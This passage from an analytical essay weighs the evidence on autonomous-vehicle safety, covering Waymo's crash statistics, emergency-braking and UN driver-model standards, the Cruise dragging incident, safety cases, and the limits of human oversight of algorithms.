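One of the two deaths was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was slowing for a pedestrian, with its turn signal on, when a motorcycle hit its rear corner. A passing car then struck the fallen rider. The crash should count even though few people would blame the Waymo, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit from behind, and leaving out blameless crashes on only one side would bias the comparison.

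Judging by fault could also hide bad driving. In Denver in August 2026, a driver pushed another car into the back of a Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely. A car that often braked needlessly could cause many such crashes without being legally at fault, but they would still raise its total crash rate. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human drivers' cars, though the uncertainty interval ran from 65 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often.

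Judging fault is more useful for finding out what a company could fix. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes they analysed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found serious mistakes by other drivers in many of them. Both analyses relied on crash descriptions that Waymo submitted.

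### Waymo's figures for injuries

Injuries are common enough to count. Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below come from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from those counts and don't include any uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
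|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. If the figures mislead, the fault must lie in the benchmark or in the records.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers covering 7.1 million and then 56.7 million miles. In the later paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less common than for human drivers, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports, but the mileage figures come only from Waymo.

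Waymo may not have reduced deaths by 95 per cent, as it has serious injuries. Two of its three crashes in the top row were probably the fatal ones, whereas only about one in ten human crashes of that severity is fatal. With only three crashes, this could easily be bad luck.

Waymo also offers simulations as evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can test situations that a fleet might not meet for years, but the results depend on how realistically Waymo modelled other road users.

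### What counts as a crash?

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, such as one that dents a bumper, but since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. This rule, the Standing General Order, at first covered any physical contact. For example, one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

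An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set the damage thresholds for reporting crashes closer to those for police reports. A drop in total reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new thresholds rather than safer driving. Companies must still report every alleged injury and every deployed airbag. Waymo (2025) changed its public page that same month to focus on the most severe outcomes, but it still provides figures for minor crashes as downloads.

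IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for injury crashes by assuming that only 68 per cent are reported to police, which raises the human rate by 47 per cent. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo doesn't adjust its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage.

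Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed minor incidents from the driverless record. They reduced 1,692 federal reports from several companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024, to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, had a human driving or weren't really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

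Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about what people would report. If they had kept all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, far worse than the human one. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 incidents they left out, or 45 per cent. An error that large seems unlikely, because only 16 per cent of the discarded incidents across all companies showed any sign of police involvement, and the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

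### San Francisco and Austin

The IIHS study's overall figure hides wide differences between cities. The city intervals in this table follow from the crash counts.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66 to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4 to 58% lower |
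| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37 to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result because it is based on only two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports an injury crash rate 84 per cent below the human rate.

In San Francisco, the choice of human benchmark seems to explain much of the weak result. Teoh and colleagues took their human crash rate from the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, where dense streets usually have more crashes per mile. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each area into small cells and giving more weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most.

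The two methods give very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.28 in the IIHS data. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 1.36, and Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the gap. In San Francisco the correction explains only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from where the cars drive.

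Waymo's adjustment is right in principle, because a taxi that spends its day downtown should be compared with people driving downtown. But an adjustment that raises the human crash rate so much needs to be checked by someone outside the company, and Waymo has published the data needed to do that. Even without the adjustment, Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is about half the regional human rate in the IIHS study, although Waymo's figure includes minor injuries that police might never have recorded.

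### Night driving, new cars and empty seats

Some differences between Waymo's cars and other traffic are harder to adjust for. About 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, which would make the comparison unfair to Waymo. The official mileage data don't separate day from night, so nobody can check this.

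Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age seems to explain little of the difference in safety. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers generally and 90 per cent less frequent than for drivers of 2018 to 2021 models. Waymo describes the study as still under peer review.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, and the fall in crashes of all kinds also supports it.

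Some people would prefer to compare the cars with a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than the average human's doesn't make a car "safe", since that average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover, but suppose impaired drivers covered 2 per cent of the miles and had 30 per cent of the crashes. The crash rate for unimpaired drivers would then be about 71 per cent of the average, and an 82 per cent reduction compared with all drivers would be a 75 per cent reduction compared with unimpaired ones.

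A more serious limit is that the 271 million miles were driven by different versions of the software over several years. A version that had driven 50 million miles without a death could still have a rate of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. Its makers would be relying on the older versions' record and their own tests to show that nothing important had got worse.

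The miles also provide little evidence about safety outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are meant to work. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and none of its current cities gets much snow. Waymo has driven on freeways too, but *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that it paused that service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with construction sites. A good record on city streets could not have shown whether the cars were ready for construction sites on freeways.

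### Why Tesla has no comparable figure

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Tesla must report crashes under the Standing General Order, but no national rule requires any company to report its mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for Tesla. A useful rate would also have to separate miles with an employee on board, who may prevent crashes, from miles without one. The study by Teoh and colleagues ended before the service began, and its results apply only to Waymo. The public evidence can't show whether Tesla's service is safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

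A first answer takes fairly few miles. Human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles off the freeways, so about 860,000 miles without a comparable crash would show that a driverless service was no worse than human drivers on this measure. A company with a good record could publish this evidence within months of starting, although the evidence would not cover deaths.

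The same problem affected Cruise, a General Motors company that ran driverless taxis until 2023. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving its cars that people might have reported to the police, but without the mileage they couldn't tell whether that was many or few. In a letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, a single up-to-date record for each crash, and an end to reports whose whole description is blacked out. This would cost companies very little, since they already know how far their cars have driven.

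### Why haven't city totals fallen?

Zipper (2026) concludes in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know whether they are. He is right about deaths and about most companies, but there is now much stronger evidence about injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026) looks at citywide totals instead, which should be falling if driverless cars prevent so many crashes. San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, while deaths rose from 26 to 27. In Phoenix, 80 pedestrians died in 2019 and 109 in 2023.

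This objection fails in Phoenix, because Waymo drove only about one in every 3,700 non-freeway miles there in 2023. It is more reasonable in San Francisco. Waymo drove about 37 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025, and by its own benchmark human drivers would have had about 250 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 25 for its cars. Police would have recorded only some of those 250, and many would have involved two human-driven cars, so Waymo might have reduced the official total by roughly 100. A change that small is hard to tell from normal yearly variation, but the effect should become visible if the fleet keeps growing.

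Driverless taxis will reduce injuries only if they replace enough human driving. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds a car to the road, and so does an empty taxi on its way to a customer. The calculation should start from the miles Waymo's cars replace, not from the growth in total traffic, which Waymo argues would have to exceed 80 per cent before crashes increased. If its cars have 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, injuries fall only when more than 18 per cent of the cars' miles replace human-driven ones. The share is probably that high, but confirming it requires evidence about how people travel, which crash rates don't provide.

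Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long written about autonomous vehicle safety, argues that crashing less often on average isn't enough, because a car could do that while putting pedestrians at more risk or driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person. Waymo's figures are reassuring on the first concern, with 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93, and 9 that injured cyclists instead of 65. But Waymo's recall over passing stopped school buses shows that the second concern remains, since a car can drive dangerously many times before it hits anyone.

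### Releasing the cars before they are nearly perfect

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves of RAND used a model to compare introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they were much safer. According to Waymo's summary, introducing them earlier prevented more harm.

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on a set of roads, and driverless cars could take over all of that driving. Cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers are ready now, and cars that are 90 per cent safer will be ready in ten years. Using the first kind until then would save 10 lives a year, or 100 in all, compared with waiting.

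The argument assumes that releasing the early cars doesn't delay the better ones. If a terrible crash turned the public against the technology and delayed the better cars by two years, 80 more people would die in each of those years, and the 160 deaths would outweigh the 100 lives saved. Such a backlash is quite plausible. Teoh and colleagues say that two notorious crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other Cruise, were enough to shut down both programmes. But early release could instead bring the better cars sooner, if engineers learn things from ordinary driving that they would not have learned from tests.

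It also assumes that the early cars are known to be 10 per cent safer. If they are 10 per cent more dangerous, the same policy leads to 100 more deaths, and distinguishing the two cases by deaths alone would take many billions of miles by Kalra and Paddock's method. Counts of injuries and less serious crashes can reveal the difference much sooner. A city could therefore let a company start with a small fleet and allow more cars only if its injury record was better than that of local drivers. This would risk far fewer lives than a full release and still produce the evidence.

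## What must be shown about how a vehicle responds to a crash?

Crash counts don't show whether a car slowed enough to make a collision survivable, or what it did next if an injured person was in front of its wheels. The seconds before and after impact therefore need separate evidence, including for cars that people already drive. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. The software has decision authority for a second or two, because it acts before anyone could approve its decision.

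### What an emergency brake must do

NHTSA issued FMVSS 127, a performance standard for automatic emergency braking, in May 2024. A new car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. In tests at the top of the 62 mph range, the driver also presses the brake, but not hard enough. The car must also brake automatically for a vehicle at up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, even if it can't stop in time. NHTSA corrected a mistake in one of the pedestrian tests that November, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

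Two further tests check that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily. It drives at 50 mph over a steel plate in the road, and then between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 *g* of braking in either test.

Two scenarios are very few for this kind of error, because there are far more opportunities for false alarms than for real emergencies. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A system that braked hard for no reason once every 50,000 miles would do so 20 times per million miles, or five times for every crash, even if it could prevent all the crashes. Truckers have complained that overpass shadows or guardrails on bends set off the brakes. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in a traffic lane.

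The field evidence for AEB in cars is good. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, compared millions of cars with and without it. Owners who buy safety equipment may drive differently, so the researchers used crashes in which the car was struck from behind as a control, since AEB can do little to prevent those. If both groups of cars are struck equally often but the group with AEB hits the car in front half as often, AEB is the likely reason. PARTS estimated that AEB prevented 46 per cent of front-to-rear crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023.

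Pedestrians have benefited less. PARTS found a 9 per cent reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. An IIHS study in 2022 found a 27 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no benefit on dark roads without street lights. Many pedestrian deaths happen on such roads, so it makes sense for a standard to require tests in the dark.

The standard doesn't yet bind anyone. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, whose headline prematurely presents the extension as final. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that model-year 2025 cars struggled at high speeds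 and in low light in preliminary tests. An industry lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if manufacturers improve their systems anyway. The agency worries that some cars would fail the tests and become illegal to sell. That is a reasonable worry about the compliance date, but the poor results in the dark are also the best argument for the standard. We can't be sure from the record of existing systems how well stricter ones would work, because a car that must react at 90 mph has to act on more distant and less certain detections, which could easily cause more false alarms.

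### A model driver with a reaction time

An automatic emergency braking system only has to do better than a driver who failed to brake, but a self-driving car needs a standard for which crashes it should have avoided. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h, uses a simulated driver to define such a standard.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains two models of a driver. In the first, the driver can only brake. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car in the next lane, going 40 km/h, starts to move in front of it. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. The model driver takes no notice until the other car has drifted 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane, because drivers normally wander that much. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and the brakes take 0.6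 seconds to reach their full deceleration of 0.774 *g*.

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Gap used up (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Moving to the brake | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Braking force builds up | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.18 | 10.0 |

If the gap is more than 10 metres when the drift becomes noticeable, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it. With a gap of 8 metres, the model driver would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 18 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable. But software that began braking after 0.2 seconds would need a gap of only 4.7 metres to avoid the crash. According to the regulation, an automated car may be able to avoid some crashes that a good driver could not.

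A separate formula in the regulation sets a firm minimum. It uses the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed *v*, at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 30 cm inside the lane. The automated car must avoid the crash if that time is greater than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

provided that the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In the example this comes to 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other car is of ordinary width and drifts sideways at 1 metre per second from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, the model driver's 10 metres will have shrunk to about 5.7 by then, so the formula is somewhat stricter than the model driver.

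The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen for the model driver. If the two delays added up to 1.5 seconds instead of 1.15, the model driver would need nearly 12 metres, and a crash that began with an 11-metre gap would no longer count against the manufacturer. When researchers ran both of the regulation's models on 38 real near-crashes, one model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases. A regulator who used that model would excuse some crashes that ordinary drivers avoid.

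In the second model, the driver can anticipate danger and brake gently early. This is closer to what most people mean by a careful driver, who slows down when a car in the next lane begins to edge over. The model is also harder to check, because people agree far less about how much caution a scene calls for than about how fast a driver's foot can move.

### "Careful and competent" in British and UN law

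British law compares automated vehicles with a careful human driver but does not specify that driver's reaction time. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them.

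The first aim is more demanding than beating the average driver. The second prevents a manufacturer from meeting the first while making traffic more dangerous overall, for example with cars that never hit anybody but stop where others run into them.

The principles are still a draft. The government published ten on 17 June 2026, including one that vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the consultation's closing date. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that officials will also use the principles to evaluate each fleet yearly and expect the full framework by late 2027.

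The UN's rules for fully automated driving are slightly further along. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the same text under two treaties. Countries in the first, which dates from 1958, accept one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the second, which has no such arrangement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The regulation under the 1958 treaty will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

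UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that driverless vehicles must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder and continuous monitoring after sale. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft rules set no numerical performance requirements. One requirement was that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events", which every manufacturer will claim to satisfy.

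Manufacturers may also choose how to define the human driver. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have them explain their method, but it doesn't presume that any one method is better. One company could use a reaction-time model and another could use crash data from a selected group of drivers. Some flexibility is sensible, because a regulator can't use a model of motorway cut-ins to judge how a car should respond to a child on a side street. However, two cars could both be "competent and careful" and still differ a good deal in which crashes they avoid.

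### What Cruise's car did after it had stopped

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after most minor collisions. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and did not detect the woman beneath the car, so the car moved to clear the road as it would after a minor collision. Engineers from the consulting firm Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking what it was.

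Under Regulation 157, a car with a lane-keeping system must already respond to any collision that a competent and careful driver would recognise, for example by stopping, if national traffic rules require it. Drafters are still working out the details of guidance for the new UN rules. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs deals with vehicles that must be moved before anyone can verify that the driving system still works. Moving a vehicle before that check can be necessary on a motorway, but Cruise's car did its worst harm in that situation.

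Cruise then damaged its own case. Its staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next morning, but did not mention it aloud. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show the full video, relying on it to reveal the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end. Cruise also showed journalists a version that stopped before the dragging, and left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

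California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It later paid penalties of $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors over a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

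### Why the mileage had not tested this

Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver by then. In its recall notice, the company estimated that a similar crash could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have had a 5 to 39 per cent chance of at least one such crash in 5 million miles. A record with no such crashes was therefore likely, whether or not the software could handle one.

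The earlier collisions were also falsely reassuring. Suppose the cars had pulled over safely after each of 50 minor crashes, none of which left a person under the car. By the rule of three, the failure rate after minor crashes would probably be below 6 per cent, but we would have learned nothing about what a car does when somebody is under it.

Crash rates would also not have revealed the failure after it happened. The impact and the dragging count as one crash, and a table that assigned blame would probably have attributed it to the human driver who hit the woman first. To find the fault beforehand, Cruise needed a direct test, such as putting a dummy under a car on a closed track and checking that the car stayed still. Such a test would have cost little, but it was hard to think of.

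### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and stayed at the scene, and that the company called the emergency services. The child stood up and had minor injuries. This response was much better than Cruise's, but the situation was also much easier because the child was not trapped.

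Waymo added that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the car and the driver both brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, the difference between the two impact speeds means the car started braking only about 0.3 seconds sooner, which is plausible for software.

The phrase "in the same situation" is the weak point because it assumes the human driver would also have approached at 17 mph. If that driver needed one second to react and hit the child at 14 mph, the child must have appeared about 8.8 metres ahead. A driver who had slowed to 12 mph because it was drop-off time would have travelled 5.4 metres while reacting and 1.9 metres while braking, and stopped about 1.5 metres short of the child.

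Reviewers of the model established that it fairly describes how quickly people respond, but they did not establish that 17 mph was the right speed outside that school that morning. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was suitably cautious near a school with young pedestrians about, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own. Neither seems to have confirmed or rejected the 14 mph figure, and Waymo did not publish the simulation behind it, so for now it is a company's estimate about its own crash. To check it, an investigator would need the recorded positions and speeds, the model's settings, and results for a range of approach speeds.

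### Making the safety case

The new UN rules centre on the safety case, which consists of claims, arguments for believing them and evidence for those arguments. A safety case is meant to force manufacturers to ask, before a crash, questions such as how the vehicle responds when a dummy is under it and how fast it should drive near a school.

For the Cruise fault, part of a safety case might look like this:

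- Claim: after a collision, the car will not move while a person may be touching it or underneath it.
- Argument: the sensors can detect a person in those positions, and if they are blocked or disagree, the car stays still until a human has checked.
- Evidence: trials with adult and child dummies in different positions, in the dark and with damaged sensors, along with records of how the car behaved after real collisions.

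An independent reviewer then tries to refute the argument. She might point out that no sensor covers the space under the car's floor, or that the human who checks sees the same camera images as the software. Either objection would defeat the argument even if the car had passed every trial.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Philip Koopman, the engineer who argued that a good average crash rate isn't enough, led the drafting. The standard gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that a manufacturer must consider or give a reason for leaving out. These lists are probably its most useful part, since the manufacturer doesn't have to rely on its own engineers to think of everything. The standard also requires independent assessment and indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in service, that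 an assumption was false. It sets no minimum score and doesn't require any particular technology.

Waymo published its own safety case framework in 2023. Its main claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and the supporting argument covers equipment faults, bad driving behaviour and problems in running the service. The company combines several kinds of evidence, including crash rates and simulated conflicts, and sets criteria that each software release must meet. Outsiders can judge whether this method is sensible, but they can't judge whether the evidence supports the claims because Waymo hasn't published the complete case.

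The main criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could kill someone. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, left many hazards unresolved and missed the ones that probably caused the fire.

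This is a serious objection to safety cases that no hostile reviewer has read. Paying reviewers to find gaps and publishing the gaps they find can partly answer it. SAE, an engineering organisation, has proposed a related requirement for the UN rules. Under its *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer whose car was in a collision during approval testing would have to find the root cause. If the driving system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, what it had changed.

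A second problem is that "no unreasonable risk" sets no numerical limit. The defibrillator task force set its error rates in advance, so a device could fail. A regulator who receives a thousand pages of argument can always ask for more, but will find it hard to say exactly which requirement the manufacturer has failed to meet. Fixed limits and safety cases work best together, with limits for situations that a laboratory can repeat, such as cut-ins and dummies in the road, and a safety case for the rest.

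### Choosing between victims

Philosophers and journalists have given much attention to the case where a car can't avoid hitting someone and its software determines whom. The rules issued in 2017 by Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving put human life above animals and property, and forbid any choice between victims based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. A manufacturer may program a car to reduce the number of people injured, but may not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk. The commission also thought that true dilemmas depend too much on the particular situation to be settled in advance by a general rule.

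The public doesn't entirely agree with the German rule. The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018, collected nearly 40 million choices from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and, contrary to the rule, the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in much of East Asia. The respondents were volunteers, disproportionately young men, and even if most people did prefer to spare the young, that would be a poor reason to program vehicles to do so.

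Engineers often object that such dilemmas almost never occur. The car would have to know enough about both victims to compare them and have enough control to choose between them, yet be unable to stop. In nearly every real case, braking hard in its own lane is the best it can do. This is a good reason not to spend much of an approval process on such cases. But cars also shift risk from one road user to another in ordinary driving. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist on its right moves closer to the traffic on its left, and it makes thousands of such small adjustments every day. These are a better subject for testing than a choice between a doctor and a child, because injury rates for each kind of road user can show their effects.

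### Sending the right ambulance

After a crash, an algorithm may also affect how quickly help arrives. Some cars automatically call an emergency centre when they crash, and a few services use data from the car's sensors to estimate whether anyone is badly hurt. The call handler can then send paramedics or warn a trauma centre before anyone at the scene has phoned.

An expert panel led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended treating a crash as urgent when the estimated chance of a severe injury is at least 20 per cent. By the threshold formula in the first section, the panel in effect considered missing a severe injury four times as bad as sending a trauma team unnecessarily.

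Douglas Kononen and colleagues published a model for this purpose in 2011, based on American crash investigations from 1999 to 2008. It uses the sudden change in speed, the direction of impact, seat belt use, the number of impacts, the type of vehicle, and whether any occupant is a woman or aged 55 or over. Its AUC was 0.84, and at the 20 per cent threshold its sensitivity was 40 per cent and its specificity 98 per cent.

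If 20 of 1,000 crashes cause a severe injury, the model flags 8 of those 20 and about 20 of the other 980, so about 29 per cent of its flags are right. The flags are well worth having if they prompt a faster response in addition to the usual one. However, the figures come from crash records, so they can't show whether dispatchers act on the flags or whether more people survive. The model also excludes rollovers, which need a separate model.

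The same accuracy would be indefensible if a dispatcher sent ambulances only to flagged crashes. Of the 20 severely injured people, 12 would get no help until somebody at the scene called for it, and some of them would be alone on an empty road at night.

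## Does a human supervisor reduce the proof an algorithm needs?

An emergency dispatcher can use a crash model that misses 60 per cent of severe injuries, because somebody at the scene will usually phone anyway. Lawmakers often apply similar reasoning to any tool that only advises, assuming that it needs less proof than a tool that decides alone because a person will catch its mistakes. A 2016 American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

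The dispatcher doesn't have to notice that the model is wrong, though, because the phone call supplies the missing information. A supervisor usually does have to notice, and must also leave correct outputs alone. Let *e* be the share of cases that the algorithm gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overturns. The error rate of the two together is

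*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

which is lower than *e* only if

*d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the algorithm is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the right-hand side is 19. A supervisor who corrects half of its errors must overturn fewer than 2.6 per cent of its correct outputs to reduce the total number of errors. For an algorithm that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. The better the algorithm, the harder it is for a supervisor to improve on it, if all errors are equally bad. But a supervisor who catches a rare fatal error may be worth having even if she adds several trivial ones.

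### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's output, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

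An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by having an employee approve every output. The second kind assumes that officials know when to depart from the output, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they don't. London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, usually for the worse, as Angelova and colleagues also found. Some rules on meaningful involvement rely on explanations of the output, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

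Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. People may overlook a danger because no alert sounded, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Green cites research showing that training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

He also thinks that oversight rules do harm by making weak tools look safe. In *Loomis*, the court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it has to be good enough to justify those changes. Oversight can also shift blame from a tool to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

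Green is right that agencies should have to show, before using a tool, that it improves officials' decisions and that officials can oversee it as planned. He is less convincing when he suggests that a tool nobody would trust to work alone shouldn't advise either, since a mediocre tool can still help someone who decides badly without it. He also cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors.

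### Are people and AI better together?

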